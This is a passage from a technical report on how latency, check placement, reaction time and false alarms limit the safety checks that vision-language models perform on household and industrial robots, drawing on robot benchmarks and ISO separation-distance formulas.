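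Those models date from September 2025, and this ability has improved quickly since then. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains on a test of whether a model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives the scores from Google's charts as 97.9% for ER 2 and 47.2% for its predecessor, ER 1.6, which was about four months older. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9% on the same test. If progress continues at this rate, recognizing a visible hazard may soon be a minor problem compared with the limits on timing.

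Google introduced a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, along with ER 2 in July 2026. It comes closer to testing a check on subtasks, because it covers a model that gives orders to a robot. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures three abilities:

- refusing unsafe tool calls, which are the commands that pass between the reasoning model and the movement model
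- predicting whether a task is possible
- asking a human to step in when the model is uncertain

The third ability matters because it adds an option besides approving and rejecting. If the image doesn't show whether a mug is full, the robot can ask.

Google put the results in a separate safety report, which Eide and Holt cite as *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Evaluations*, dated July 29, 2026. The launch announcement gives no score for ASIMOV-Agentic, as Utomo points out, so it doesn't establish how often ER 2 would let an unsafe command through. Even an excellent score would leave part of the problem open. Eide and Holt note that the ASIMOV tests evaluate the model and leave out sensor errors, inaccurate motors and the way small disturbances add up on a real robot. (They work for a company that is developing its own certification scheme for robots, so they have an interest in finding such tests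 insufficient.)

Hazards are harder to predict when the world changes after the instruction. A check can't detect a child who is still in the next room, but it can account for a child being in the house. Choosing how to respond is difficult, though. Suppose a child near the table reaches into the robot's path during one in 200 subtasks. A check that blocked every subtask while the child was near would prevent that accident, but it would also block 199 harmless subtasks, and the family would probably turn it off. It would be better to let the robot continue in a way that makes a sudden reach less dangerous.

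### Instructions about how to move

A subtask sentence can specify how the robot should act as well as its goal. In Google DeepMind's (2025) system, the upper model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gives the movement model a natural-language instruction for each step. The check could therefore change "carry the tea to the guest" to "carry the tea to the guest slowly and keep it upright."

This is the best reply to the argument in one respect, because an instruction about manner can affect the arm's motion between checks. If the lower layer follows it, the arm is already moving slowly when the child appears, and no check has to happen in time to slow it.

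The benefit of slowing down depends on the hazard. If the robot's hand slows from 0.5 to 0.25 meters per second, its braking distance at 2 meters per second squared falls from about 6 centimeters to under 2. In the earlier example of a hard contact, the peak force falls from about 100 newtons to about 50. But slowing down adds little time to avoid a collision with a person who walks toward the hand. If the person starts half a meter away and walks at 1.6 meters per second, they meet the hand after 0.27 seconds instead of 0.24.

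All this depends on whether the lower layer follows the subtask sentence. The word "slowly" has no fixed value in meters per second, and a network trained on recordings will connect it with slower movement only if its training included that connection. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since the robots in the SafeStage tests responded poorly to specific warnings.

Google's tests of ER 2 also suggest that a lot can go wrong between the instruction and the movement. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a human who controlled the robot remotely, but 60.0% when it directed a movement model on a real robot. If the tasks were comparable, the movement model lowered the score by 14 percentage points. These scores measure task performance rather than care, but a lower layer that has trouble completing a task will probably also have trouble doing it carefully.

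A developer can avoid this uncertainty by having the check set a numerical speed limit that a fast module enforces at every step. The slow model still determines when caution is necessary, but the protection no longer depends on how the lower layer interprets a word.

### Recognizing the moment to intervene

The most direct solution is to check more often, which helps only if the model can tell from video when a situation is becoming dangerous. Models have been worse at this than at judging written descriptions. Jindal and colleagues found that accuracy in recognizing risks was 27% lower with video than with text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

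The video part of ASIMOV-2.0 also tests timing. Jindal and colleagues used Veo 3, a video generator, to turn injury reports into clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. Five people annotated each clip. The researchers kept a clip only if its annotators agreed well enough and the standard deviation of their intervention times was below one second, which left 287 clips.

The model then has to find the last moment when an intervention could have prevented the injury. In one example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model puts that moment at 3.5 seconds into the video.

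Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average and were within 0.5 seconds of the human answer in 56% of the videos. The models differed widely, which Jindal and colleagues think may reflect how much video each was trained on.

An answer counts as within 0.5 seconds whether it is early or late. But a robot that intervenes 0.4 seconds after the last possible moment fails to prevent the injury, while one that intervenes 0.4 seconds early may interrupt something harmless. Jindal and colleagues therefore also counted early and late answers separately, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than GPT-5.

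The question is also easier than the one a robot faces, because the model is given a finished clip and can use later events to work out when someone should have stepped in. A robot has to decide without seeing what happens next.

For ER 2, Hansen and Xu report a different measure, moment-finding. The model has to identify the video frame in which an important event happens, such as when a robot should stop pouring coffee. ER 2 was accurate in 91.3% of cases, and its answers were an average of 0.96 seconds from the correct moment.

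ER 2's 0.96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.75 come from different videos and different questions, so the higher number does not show that ER 2 is worse. "When is the cup full?" is about something visible in the frame, while "When was it last possible to prevent the burn?" also requires an estimate of how fast the person and the robot can move.

The same average error could come from a model that is off by about a second in every video or from one that is nearly exact in most videos and off by many seconds in a few. ER 2's high accuracy suggests that it is closer to the second. For a robot, that could mean that most pours stop at the right level and a few overflow onto the table.

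Timing error is also separate from latency. A model might identify the right frame exactly but take ten seconds to do so, or answer in a tenth of a second and be wrong by a full second. On a live robot, both can delay the response. If the model places the moment $e$ seconds too late and needs $L$ seconds to compute its answer, the answer arrives late by:

$$t_{\text{late}} = e + L$$

At 50 milliliters per second, a timing error that stops the pour 0.96 seconds late adds 48 milliliters, more than the last centimeter of a typical mug can hold. A latency of half a second adds another 25 milliliters. The latency is easier to correct, because a developer who knows it can have the robot stop half a second earlier. The timing error varies from one pour to the next, so the only remedy is a wider margin, such as filling the mug less.

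Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 runs four times as fast as much larger models, with the "sub-second latency" that robots need to operate safely. Whether just under a second is fast enough depends on the hazard. It may well be enough for pouring if the model predicts when to stop, but a falling object lands in half that time.

In Google's tests, ER 2 also halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. Utomo reports that it scored 93.0% for people within one meter, up from 51.1% for ER 1.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.4%.

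This is a real improvement for someone who stands beside the robot for a minute, because the model has many chances to detect them. It helps less when someone walks straight toward the arm. A person one meter away who walks at 1.6 meters per second reaches the arm in about 0.63 seconds. If the model receives one image a second and takes 0.3 seconds to process it, it produces an answer in time in about a third of cases, without counting the time the robot needs to brake. At 93% accuracy, it produces a correct answer in time in about 30% of cases.

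Google doesn't present the feature as a substitute for certified protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, says that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system." *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the newer model, tells users not to rely on that model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

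### How fast an upper layer can run

Even a model with perfect timing needs to finish its computation in time. To guarantee that a check prevents a hazard, whenever the hazard begins, a developer has to satisfy:

$$T + L + S \le H$$

Here $S$ is the time the robot takes to stop moving after the check returns its answer. In the earlier kitchen example, the lower layer could spend 0.6 seconds on old actions and 0.25 seconds on braking, so $S$ was 0.85 seconds. A robot that detects a person 3 meters away has about 1.9 seconds to respond, so with a latency of 0.3 seconds it needs a check at least every 0.7 seconds or so. For a hand that appears half a meter away, $L + S$ is already greater than $H$, so no refresh rate is high enough.

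The shortest possible latency depends on the size of the model and the computer it runs on. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate it with VLA-Perf, a calculation tool from NVIDIA. For each operation in a network, the tool takes the longer of two times, the time for the arithmetic and the time to move the data from memory:

$$t = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

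It then adds up the time for the operations and any time on the network. The result is an upper limit on speed because it assumes ideal software. In Jiang and colleagues' measurements, π0 on an RTX 4090 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

The table shows the predicted number of complete passes per second, from images to a chunk of actions, for π0 and three hypothetical larger versions. Jetson Thor is the onboard computer from the GR00T N1.7 timings, and the B100 is a data-center GPU.

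| Model size | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | Too large for its memory | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | Too large for its memory | Too large for its memory | 9.6 |

The time in the first row includes running the action module, which a check doesn't need. On Jetson Thor, processing the images and running π0's VLM takes about 26 of the 53 milliseconds, so these two steps alone could run almost 38 times a second. A check with a VLM of this size could be fast enough for many hazards, if one pass were sufficient and a model this small were accurate enough.

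A check that only answers yes or no needs little more than one pass. Writing a sentence takes longer, because a language model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read all the model's parameters from memory again. The 9.1-billion-parameter version contains a language model of 6.5 billion parameters, which takes up 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Jetson Thor can read 270 gigabytes a second, so the formula gives a minimum of:

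$$t_{\text{token}} = \frac{13}{270} \approx 0.048\ \text{seconds}$$

A ten-token sentence such as "put the bowl down and move back" would take about half a second, plus the time for the first pass over the images. Two hundred tokens of reasoning would take almost ten seconds. On a B100, which reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, the same reasoning would take about a third of a second. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 could cut all these times to roughly a quarter.

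Extra reasoning made models better at following physical rules, but on a robot's own computer it could take longer than the whole subtask. Utomo notes that Google recommends a medium level of reasoning for ER 2 to limit latency, but its sample code uses a high level.

A check that has to judge movement may also need several images, since one image of a child beside the table doesn't show whether the child is approaching or leaving. Jiang and colleagues estimate that on Jetson Thor, a pass of π0 takes 53 milliseconds with the current images alone, 123 with 100 earlier time steps, and 768 with 1,000. A short history thus adds fairly little time, but a long one could use up most of the time available.

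Running the model on a server is usually faster than running it on the robot, even over a wireless connection. Under Jiang and colleagues' assumptions about each network, a pass of π0 on a B100 takes 3.3 milliseconds over a fast cable, 8.4 over Wi-Fi 7, 27.8 over 5G and 73.0 over 4G. With a 4G connection to a distant data center, it takes 273.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the network.

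On that last connection, the robot gets 3.7 answers a second if it waits for each one before sending the next images, and 50.5 if it sends them without waiting. Either way, each answer is based on images that are 273 milliseconds old by the time it arrives. If a hand leaves the robot 310 milliseconds to react, the robot would have less than 40 milliseconds left to stop.

More frequent checks can also slow the lower layer if both share a computer. In Jiang and colleagues' estimate for a two-layer version of π0 on Jetson Thor, each VLM pass takes 20.3 milliseconds and each lower-layer pass takes 32.3. The number of lower-layer passes per second is then what fits in the remaining time:

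$$f_{\text{lower}} = \frac{1 - 0.0203\, f_{\text{upper}}}{0.0323}$$

The lower layer can run 27.8 times a second with five upper-layer passes a second, and 24.7 times with ten. With 20, it would drop to about 18. This slowdown may be acceptable if the checker is a small model. But a larger checker that wrote a ten-token sentence every second would use about half of the computer's time on the sentence alone, so adding it to guard against slow reactions could slow them further.

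### Faster features without a sentence

The upper layers that run at 8 or 10 hertz don't by themselves make the check faster, because they output latent commands, and a safety model that takes sentences like "pick up the blue bowl" as input can't process those.

A separate VLM could instead check the instruction behind the latent command against each new image, since "pick up the blue bowl" might be acceptable in one image and unacceptable in the next. The rate of this check would depend on the speed of that VLM, not on the 8 hertz rate of Helix's upper layer. The robot would also need a way to act on the result, such as a stop command, because the instruction itself wouldn't change.

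Another option is to train a detector on the network's internal features. Li and colleagues built one called SAFE, which predicts when a VLA is about to fail at an unfamiliar manipulation task. They evaluated how soon it detects a failure as well as how often it is right. A detector like this can keep up with latent commands, but it would flag only the kinds of failure its training covered, and it doesn't produce a sentence that a person could review.

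### Checks that an event triggers

Instead of running at fixed intervals, a check can run as soon as something happens. This removes the wait for the next refresh. If a detector needs $D$ seconds to recognize the event and the check needs $L$ seconds, the answer is ready after:

$$t_{\text{wait}} = D + L$$

With a detector that takes 0.05 seconds and a check that takes 0.3, the wait is 0.35 seconds, compared with up to 1.3 seconds for a check that runs once a second. A person approaching from one meter away arrives in 0.63 seconds, which leaves 0.28 seconds, just enough for the robot to brake if the stop command doesn't have to wait for old actions to finish. The hand at half a meter still arrives before the robot can stop, because the check alone takes nearly all the available time.

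Some robots already work this way for problems with the task. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists a version of GR00T 2 in which a VLM pauses when the robot stalls or drops something, repairs the problem and resumes. A stalled arm is fairly easy to detect from the joint positions. Defining an event that covers a child starting to reach for the tea is harder.

A check triggered by an event runs only if the detector recognizes that event. A detector for people won't respond to a slipping bowl, and one that measures force won't respond to a person who hasn't touched anything yet. Keeping the regular checks as well would be sensible, so that a missed event delays the check instead of preventing it.

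False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. A detector that processes ten images a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of them triggers an unnecessary check every ten seconds on average. If the robot pauses for each check, it will stop unnecessarily about six times a minute. A developer could require two or three alarms in a row, but each additional image adds a tenth of a second to $D$.

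Google's streaming interface could support such a trigger, because the developer's software already decides when to prompt the model. The software could send a prompt when a detector finds a person, instead of waiting for the next heartbeat. But at one image a second, the latest image might not show the person yet, so the prompt would have to include what the detector found, for example "a person is within one meter on the left."

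A detector that can find the person could also stop the arm directly. Waiting 0.3 seconds for a language model to confirm the danger makes sense only if an unnecessary stop would be harmful, as when the robot is carrying a full cup of tea. In most other cases, the robot can stop first and run the check while it stands still.

Eide and Holt propose that the robot then follow a fixed sequence. It secures anything it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible and waits for help. A VLM could help with several of these steps, such as finding a safe place for the tea, and could judge when the area is clear again. A one-second delay is usually harmless at that point because the robot is no longer moving toward anyone.

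## What the time spent checking costs

A 0.3-second check can add more than a second to a short subtask or no time at all, depending on where the developer places it. A blocking check must finish before the robot may act, and the developer can place one before each subtask or before each action chunk. A parallel check runs while the robot moves and can stop or alter the motion. The developer can let the robot move at full or reduced speed during this check.

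The table compares these four placements for a subtask that takes two seconds without a check. The robot's hand moves at 0.5 meters per second at full speed and half that at reduced speed, and each chunk lasts half a second. Both parallel checks start when the movement starts.

| Placement | What the check delays | Time added | Movement before the first verdict | Tasks that suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
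| Blocking, before each subtask | The start of the subtask | 0.3 s | None | Many short steps in a row |
| Blocking, before each chunk | Every half second of movement | 1.2 s | None | Pouring, stirring, walking |
| Parallel, with power to stop | Nothing | None | 15 cm | Cutting and other steps that the robot can't undo |
| Parallel, slowed until the verdict | Full speed | 0.15 s | 7.5 cm | Throwing, catching and other fast movements |

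### Blocking checks

Blocking before each subtask adds little time if the check is fast and the steps are long. In the *τ0-VLA* tests, a robot typically made milk tea in 13 steps and about three minutes. A 0.3-second check before every step would add about four seconds. Ten seconds of written reasoning before every step would add more than two minutes, and a large model on the robot's own computer could easily need that long. Another robot tidied a makeup table in eight steps and about 30 seconds, and the same reasoning would more than triple that time.

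While the robot waits for the check, it can't start a dangerous movement, but a pan on the stove keeps heating and a bowl already in the gripper can still slip. After approving a subtask, the check doesn't run again until the next subtask. By the end of the two-second subtask in the table, the robot is relying on an approval based on an image that is 2.3 seconds old.

A developer can avoid the pause by checking the next sentence while the arm finishes the current step. But the image then shows the counter before the arm has put the bowl down, so the verdict applies to a scene that the robot is about to change.

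Blocking before each chunk keeps the verdicts more recent but breaks up the motion. If a chunk takes $E$ seconds to execute and the check takes $L_c$ seconds, the robot moves for only part of the time:

$$\text{share of time moving} = \frac{E}{E + L_c}$$

A robot that pauses for a 0.3-second check after each half-second chunk of motion spends 62.5% of its time moving. Pausing can also be dangerous. A robot pouring at 50 milliliters per second that freezes with the jug still tilted pours another 15 milliliters during the check, and a walking humanoid can't simply freeze with one foot in the air.

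The check can instead run while the robot executes the previous chunk. If the network takes 0.1 seconds and the check takes 0.3, the robot has to start computing the new chunk 0.4 seconds before the previous one ends, which is 20 steps at 50 steps a second. The arm then moves smoothly, but each action is based on an observation that is 0.4 to 0.9 seconds old, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 seconds without the check.

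Some systems already evaluate every chunk to do the task better. They compute several candidates, and a separate network, called a verifier, chooses the best one. *ELASTIC* (Li, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system, RoboMonkey, which takes over four times as long as its underlying model when it compares 16 candidates, even with specialized software. A safety check that worked this way would be hard to fit between half-second chunks.

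### Parallel checks

A check that runs in parallel and can stop the robot doesn't delay it as long as the motion passes, but the robot keeps moving while the check runs. If the check takes 0.3 seconds, the hand travels 15 centimeters in that time, and another 7.5 if it needs 0.3 seconds to stop. If the check takes a new image only once a second, the wait for a result can reach 1.3 seconds, and the hand can travel about 73 centimeters in total before it stops.

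Running a check while the robot moves is often acceptable for a reach across an empty counter. It is a poor choice for the first cut with a knife or the first drops of boiling water, because a stop command can't undo either. A developer could make the robot wait for the check before such steps and run checks in parallel with the rest.

τ0-VLA handles its instructions in parallel. A background process recomputes the subtask about once a second and stores the latest version, which the control loop reads about 30 times a second without waiting. If the upper layer is slow or fails, the robot carries on with the stored subtask. That is convenient for laundry, but a safety check shouldn't copy it, because a crashed checker would then have the same effect as one that approved everything. One remedy is to make each approval expire after a short time.

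Slowing the robot until the verdict arrives costs only part of the check's duration:

$$t_{\text{lost}} = L_c\left(1 - \frac{v_{\text{slow}}}{v_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

At half speed and with the same braking force, the hand travels about 9.5 centimeters before it stops, 7.5 during the check and about 2 while braking, compared with 22.5 at full speed. The robot loses 0.15 seconds, plus a little time to speed up again. Checking at half speed seems to be the best of the four placements for most household movements.

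Slowing to half speed during each check works only if there are gaps between checks. If a new check starts as soon as the last one ends, the robot never returns to full speed. With one 0.3-second check each second, the robot would be slow for 30% of the time, and its average speed would be 15% below full speed.

A better rule might slow the robot only when somebody is near. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes such a rule for industrial robots. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if a person enters the inner field and runs at full speed if the outer one is clear. In between, its speed rises in a straight line with the person's distance $d$:

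$$v = v_{\text{nom}}\,\frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

Here $v_{\text{nom}}$ is the normal speed, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the boundaries of the inner and outer fields. If these boundaries are 1 and 3 meters from the robot, it slows to half speed when a person is 2 meters away. The usual alternative is to run the robot at a constant speed that would be safe in the worst possible collision at that workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that this lengthens every work cycle, even when nobody is nearby.

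### How reaction time becomes distance

Engineers have a standard way to convert a delay into a distance. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops early enough that a person can't reach it while it is still moving. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the distance this requires, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, write as:

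$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_p$ is the protective separation distance, the smallest distance from which the robot can still stop in time.
- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
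- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

If the person walks toward the robot at a constant speed $v_h$ and the robot approaches at $v_r$ and brakes evenly, the formula becomes:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$T_r$ is the reaction time and $T_s$ is the stopping time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses an equivalent version that splits the reaction time into sensor and control-system parts. A safety check that must finish before the robot brakes adds to $T_r$.

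Suppose the person walks at 1.6 meters per second, and the robot moves at 0.5 meters per second and needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with one of 1.3 seconds, which is the longest wait for a new sentence in the earlier kitchen example. It leaves out the allowances $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 1.3 s |
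|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 0.64 m | 2.56 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.05 m | 0.65 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Total | 0.77 m | 3.29 m |

Every extra second of reaction time adds $v_h + v_r$, or 2.1 meters, to the required distance. With the slower reaction, the robot would need more free space than many kitchens have.

Slowing the robot doesn't help much either. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the slower-reacting robot still needs about 2.66 meters. A robot that runs its check only before each subtask needs more than 5 meters if a two-second subtask follows a 0.3-second check and nothing else on the robot reacts to people.

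The allowances can add much more. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the intrusion distance for a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone who crosses it. The distance is $C = 8(d - 14)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object the curtain can detect and both are in millimeters. When $d$ is 30, the allowance is about 13 centimeters. ISO 13855 assumes that a reaching hand moves at 2.0 meters per second instead of 1.6, which would raise the two totals in the example to 0.93 and 3.93 meters.

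Humanoids make the calculation less certain. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride, so a developer has to use the longest stopping time measured in tests. A humanoid can also walk toward the person, which closes the gap faster.

Reaction times and brakes also change with use. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, braking gets weaker and the sensors become less accurate. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 meters. Weaker braking accounts for 70 centimeters of the increase, the longer reaction time for almost 16 and the sensors for 10. A person 2 meters from the robot was just far enough away before but is now 86 centimeters too close.

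Heat is one likely cause of slower checks on a robot that runs large models. Liu and Thapa Magar point out that a graphics processor slows down when it overheats or has limited power, so the same model takes longer to produce an answer. A check that met its deadline when the robot was switched on may therefore miss it an hour later.

### What the 2025 standard requires

The separation formula is now part of a full international standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers industrial robot applications and incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025). According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), the distance formulas moved to Annex L. This annex is normative, so an installation must follow it to comply with the standard. Annex M, which gives limits for contact with the body, is only informative.

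Hartmann and colleagues also report that the instruction handbook must now state the response time of every safety function. A company that used a VLM check as a safety function would have to commit to a response time for it. That would be awkward for a model that sometimes answers in half a second and sometimes in ten seconds, because the separation distance has to cover the longest case.

The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has little or no access, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a family kitchen. The arithmetic is the same there, though, and a child can run faster than 1.6 meters per second.

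### The greatest speed at a given distance

A kitchen has a fixed size, so a household robot usually has to adjust its speed to the distance available. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for this. With the person's approach speed as a positive number, it is:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - a T_r - v_h$$

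Here $d$ is the current distance, $a$ is the robot's braking deceleration and $C$ is the distance that must remain at the end. The formula comes from setting the required distance equal to the available distance and solving for the robot's speed. The stopping time no longer appears because it equals the speed divided by $a$.

The table gives the robot's greatest allowable speed, in meters per second, when a person approaches at 1.6 meters per second. It uses the deceleration from the worked example, about 1.67 meters per second squared, and leaves no distance between the robot and the person when the robot stops.

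| Distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 m | 1.78 | 1.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

A zero means that the person would reach the robot before it began to brake, so the robot must already be still. In 1.3 seconds the person walks 2.08 meters, so a robot that depended on such a slow check would have to stay still whenever somebody was within about two meters. That would rule out most work at a shared table.

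Even a robot that reacts quickly can lose much of its speed if it always plans for the worst case. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that moved objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, near a person whose movements they had recorded. The simulated reaction time was 0.15 seconds. An arm that followed the formula and stayed exactly on its path averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps.

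A second controller could swerve, and it predicted how close the arm would come to the person while stopping, taking the person's acceleration into account. It completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path, so it might hit something else. A third controller could slow down as well as swerve within set limits, and its average deviation from the path was 63% smaller than the second's. Much of the performance lost to caution therefore came from the rigid response rather than the reaction time.

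However, better prediction can't fully make up for a slow reaction. With the 0.25-meter margin in these tests, the arm must stand still under the formula when a person walking toward it comes within 0.49 meters. With a reaction time of 1.3 seconds, that distance would be 2.33 meters.

### The cost of false alarms

Checking more often reduces the reaction time but creates more opportunities for error. If a robot checks ten times a second and 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm, it stops needlessly about once every 100 seconds. Cleaning a room, one of the longer tasks in *τ0-VLA*, typically took about eight minutes, so the robot would stop needlessly almost five times while doing it.

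If each false alarm stops the robot for five seconds, the robot loses three minutes an hour. That delay may be tolerable, but people also have to decide whether to take the alarms seriously. If a real hazard occurred once every ten hours, there would be 360 false alarms for each real one. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour day would require the checker to raise no more than one in 288,000 checks.

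Checking once a second with the same error rate would cut needless stops to 3.6 an hour. It would also lengthen the longest wait by 0.9 seconds, which would add almost 1.9 meters to the required distance in the worked example.

Requiring two alarms in a row would add only 21 centimeters. If the errors were independent, a false double alarm would occur only about once every 28 hours. But they probably aren't, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A coat on a chair that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

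Many needless stops happen because sensors detect an object but can't identify it. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that factory monitoring systems treat an automated delivery vehicle like a person, so the robot slows down for both. They propose a smaller separation distance for machines, and they used thermal cameras to distinguish people from machines at up to 4 meters. A home robot could similarly keep working while a robot vacuum drives past. But if the system mistakes a person for a machine, the robot will keep only the smaller distance from that person.

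The effect of a false alarm also depends on how the robot responds. If the robot slows to half speed for one second instead of stopping, 36 false alarms an hour delay it by 18 seconds instead of three minutes. Slowing is also less likely to spill the tea. A developer could therefore let a sensitive check slow the robot and require stronger evidence before a full stop.

### Longer reasoning or earlier action

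Developers can try to improve a model's decisions by giving it more time to reason, and this reduced violations of physical rules in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests. Liu and Thapa Magar object that a robot that reasons for longer acts on older information about its surroundings.

*τ0-VLA* argues for longer reasoning. If the upper layer chooses the wrong subtask, the lower layer can't fix the mistake by moving more precisely, and the robot may already have changed the scene by the time anyone notices. In one test, the upper layer had to choose the next step in sorting four books by height. When the books started in an order absent from the training data, it chose correctly 50% of the time with a single pass and 74% with a longer search.

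A rough calculation can show when this is worth the delay. Suppose extra reasoning takes $\Delta t$ seconds and lowers the chance of a wrong decision by $\Delta p$. If changes that would make the decision unsafe or useless happen $\lambda$ times a second on average, the extra reasoning helps as long as:

$$\Delta p > \lambda\,\Delta t$$

If the book search took ten seconds, a gain of 24 percentage points would justify it as long as such changes happened less often than once every 42 seconds. An empty table would easily meet that condition, but a kitchen with two children in it might not. The calculation also gives both kinds of error equal weight, even though missing a child's hand is dangerous and swapping the wrong books is harmless.

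Liu and Thapa Magar reach a similar view without a formula. They expect longer reasoning to help in a difficult scene that changes slowly, and frequent updates to help in one that changes fast. Risk might first fall and then rise as a robot computes for longer. In their own experiment, delays increased safety violations, but this can't show whether longer reasoning would reduce risk, because they delayed the network's output without giving it extra computation. The experiment measured only the harm from delay.

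### Spending computation where it helps

A robot can adjust its reasoning time to the situation, taking longer only when a decision seems difficult. τ0-VLA does this when choosing subtasks. Its upper layer first proposes a subtask in a single pass. The software then checks the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, including its notes on what the robot has done so far. If these indicate enough confidence, the robot uses the proposal without further reasoning.

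Otherwise, the system starts a search. The model proposes several subtasks, and an image generator predicts how the scene would look after each one. Another model rates each result on a five-point scale from clearly wrong to clearly correct. The search continues from the best candidates for a set number of steps, and a final model uses the remaining plans as context to choose the subtask.

The search improved the results on real robots in all three tasks that *τ0-VLA* tested, with ten attempts per task:

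| Task | Successes without search | Successes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Make milk tea | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sort books by height | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Clean a room | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to establish how much performance improved on any one task. The choice of the next subtask also became more accurate with more computation, but the gains leveled off.

These tests measured success and progress, not safety. When a competing robot hit the foot of a bed, for example, the collision counted only as a failed attempt. The design also has no check for danger. The rating model learned to recognize the correct next step, so a step that is correct but dangerous could get a high score. If a model assigns high confidence to a dangerous step, the robot might never start the search that could reveal the problem. This can happen with "pick up the coffee can", which is an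 obvious choice even with a bottle balanced on top.

ELASTIC makes a similar choice within each action chunk, which models such as π0.5 refine over several rounds. More rounds make a movement more precise, while more candidates make it more likely that at least one of them is a good plan. ELASTIC adds a small network that decides, after each round, how far to refine each candidate and which ones to drop. It learns by trial and error to maximize:

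$$r = Q_{\text{task}} - \alpha L - \beta(P - 1)$$

$Q_{\text{task}}$ is the verifier's estimate of how well the task will go if the robot executes the chosen chunk, $L$ is the number of rounds, and $P$ is the average number of candidates. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the penalties for $L$ and $P$.

Li, Swamy and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to put a purple mug in a basket while a blue mug stood nearby. With its normal settings, π0.5 succeeded in 45% of 20 attempts. Computing ten candidates and choosing the best raised the success rate, and ELASTIC matched that result with 34% less latency. ELASTIC was also faster than π0.5 alone because it used about two rounds instead of ten.

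Only part of this benefit came from adapting to the situation. A fixed setting of two rounds and ten candidates did about as well as the full ten rounds and was also faster than π0.5 alone. The adaptive method had a clearer advantage when computation was limited. With about four candidates, it did better than a fixed setting with similar latency.

ELASTIC's tests also measured only task success and latency. Its formula has no term for collisions or nearby people, so it penalizes computation the same amount in an empty room as beside a child. In the mug task, the network used more candidates while the robot chose between the mugs and placed one in the basket. Extra computation at such moments can prevent a wrong choice, but it also delays the robot's response if somebody reaches for the same mug.

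Either method could take safety into account. A developer could penalize computation more heavily when a person comes near, so that the robot acts on newer images, or start τ0-VLA's search when a hazard is in view, as well as when the model's confidence is low. Liu and Thapa Magar propose a similar system, not yet built, that would use as little energy as possible while keeping the probability of a safety violation below a fixed limit. Depending on the risk, the robot could compute for longer, execute fewer actions from each chunk, take a new image, slow down or stop.

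## Fast protections that run between language updates

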